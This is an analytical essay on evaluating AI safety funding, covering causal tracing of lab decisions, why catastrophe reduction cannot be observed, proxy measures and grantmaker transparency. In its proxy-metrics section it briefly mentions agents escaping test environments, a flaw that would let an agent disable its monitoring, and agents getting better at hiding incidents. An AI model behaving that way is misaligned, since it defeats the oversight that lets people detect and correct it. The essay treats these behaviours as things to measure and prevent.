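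Evidence is useful if it is much more likely under one explanation than another. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a funded report caused a lab's new rule, then finds an early draft of the rule containing unusual wording copied from the report. If such a draft would turn up in 60% of cases where the report was the cause and 10% where it wasn't, the researcher's estimate should rise to 60%. A public statement crediting the report should change the estimate much less, because the lab might credit it even if it had already decided what to do.

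OpenAI's response to the attack on Hugging Face would be a good test case. A researcher could list every safety change that followed and check whether anyone had proposed it before investigators from METR and Redwood arrived. OpenAI would have to share internal records, which it may not want to do. In future investigations, evaluators could ask a lab to agree in advance to record how it responds to each recommendation and why.

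Tracing can give strong evidence about one decision but not about how often funded work succeeds, especially if researchers choose famous cases. They could estimate the success rate by picking 20 reports at random from everything a funder paid for in one year and tracing what happened to each. Most might have changed nothing, but donors would learn a lot from knowing the proportion.

### Why none of this measures catastrophic risk

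Suppose donors' work lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9.9%. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, that reduction would save 8 million lives on average. But nobody could observe the change, because there is only one history, in which the catastrophe either happens or doesn't.

Even if history could be rerun, a researcher would need about 1.4 million histories with the funding and 1.4 million without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If someone initially thought it equally likely that the work had lowered the risk in this way or had done nothing, a century without a catastrophe should raise their confidence that it had worked from 50% to only 50.03%.

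Researchers have to measure things that happen earlier and more often than a catastrophe. They could track how many serious flaws outside testers find, how quickly labs fix them, whether labs delay releases because of them, and how many times agents escape from test environments per million runs. They would then have to explain why a change in one of these measures should indicate a lower risk of catastrophe.

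That explanation is stronger for some measures than for others. If a lab fixes a flaw that would let an agent disable its monitoring, it is clear how the fix could prevent serious harm. The number of people working in AI safety is a weaker measure, because those people may do little useful work or may help make models more capable. Even a fall in recorded incidents could mean that agents had become better at hiding them.

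Researchers could test parts of the explanation by planting known flaws in a test system to see whether the outside testers find them, or by trying the same attack before and after a lab's fix. A good result would make the fix more credible, but it wouldn't show how a much more capable model would behave.

### What funders could publish now

Funders could begin by studying their rejected applications and the scores they gave them. Wang could study 10,625 rejected papers because a large machine-learning conference publishes its reviews of public submissions, even those it rejects. The rejected papers with the highest average scores later ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than those chosen because one reviewer was unusually enthusiastic, which did about as well as papers chosen by lottery. This is some evidence for LTFF's practice of averaging scores, although citations may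 undervalue the unusual safety ideas that critics want it to fund.

AI safety funders publish much less than this. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names nine of its 12 evaluators. LTFF has described grants it narrowly accepted or rejected, with the details fictionalised to protect applicants. Those descriptions give donors a rough idea of LTFF's standard for funding, but nobody can use them to follow the real applicants' careers. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* describes a more open system, in which applicants post their projects and others comment on them publicly.

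Researchers can study applications without funders making individual files public. Privacy is a serious objection to publishing everything, because a rejection could embarrass an applicant and the field is so small that a project description may identify its author even without a name. For the study of 109,000 applications, FNR shared records through a secure platform, without any information that could identify applicants. AI safety funders could do the same and publish only totals. Thomas-Walters suggests asking future applicants for permission on the application form. For past applicants, programmes would need new consent or a documented legal reason to use the data.

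Funders could also publish forecasts they made before awarding grants. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reviewed Open Philanthropy's forecasts across all its causes. Staff had made 2,850, of which 1,345 were ready to score and 743 had a true-or-false result. Their accuracy was modest, with an average squared error of 0.217, where 0 is perfect and always guessing 50% scores 0.25. The person who made a forecast usually also scored it, which could have made the forecasts look more accurate than they were.

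These forecasts mostly concerned things like hiring and project milestones, so even perfect accuracy wouldn't show that the grants had reduced risk. It would be more useful to forecast what will happen if the funder rejects an application. An investigator might give a project a 20% chance of going ahead without the grant, and the funder could then check how many rejected projects went ahead. If half of the rejected projects with 20% forecasts did, its staff would be overestimating how much difference their grants make, at least for projects like these.

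Reviews of failures would help other donors avoid the same mistakes. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) gives a small example from a programme that covers many causes. Staff had estimated a 25% chance of receiving more than 40 applications, but they received 474. They concluded that they had underestimated the size and quality of the field, including organisations they hadn't known about. A similar review of a large AI safety grant would be more valuable, but grantees may hide problems if they expect to lose funding. The Austrian lottery programme told applicants in advance that it would accept failure, and about a quarter of its winners later reported that their projects hadn't met their original aims.

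These studies would cost little compared with the grants. Paying 340 people $50 each to answer a short survey would cost $17,000, while Thomas-Walters estimates that AI safety talent programmes have received at least $70 million. Staff time would cost more than the survey payments, since programmes have to clean up old records and people who understand both evaluation and AI safety are scarce. Researchers could find many of the outcomes in public job profiles and publication lists, without a survey.

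Small sample sizes are harder to fix. A programme with 15 fellows would need many years to reach 170 people in each group, so several programmes would need to agree to measure the same outcomes and pool their data. The combined result might hide one very good programme among several weak ones. Coefficient Giving says it is considering an internal project to set clearer standards for measuring career outcomes. It could also require recipients of its larger grants to follow up with narrowly rejected applicants, and pay for the extra work.
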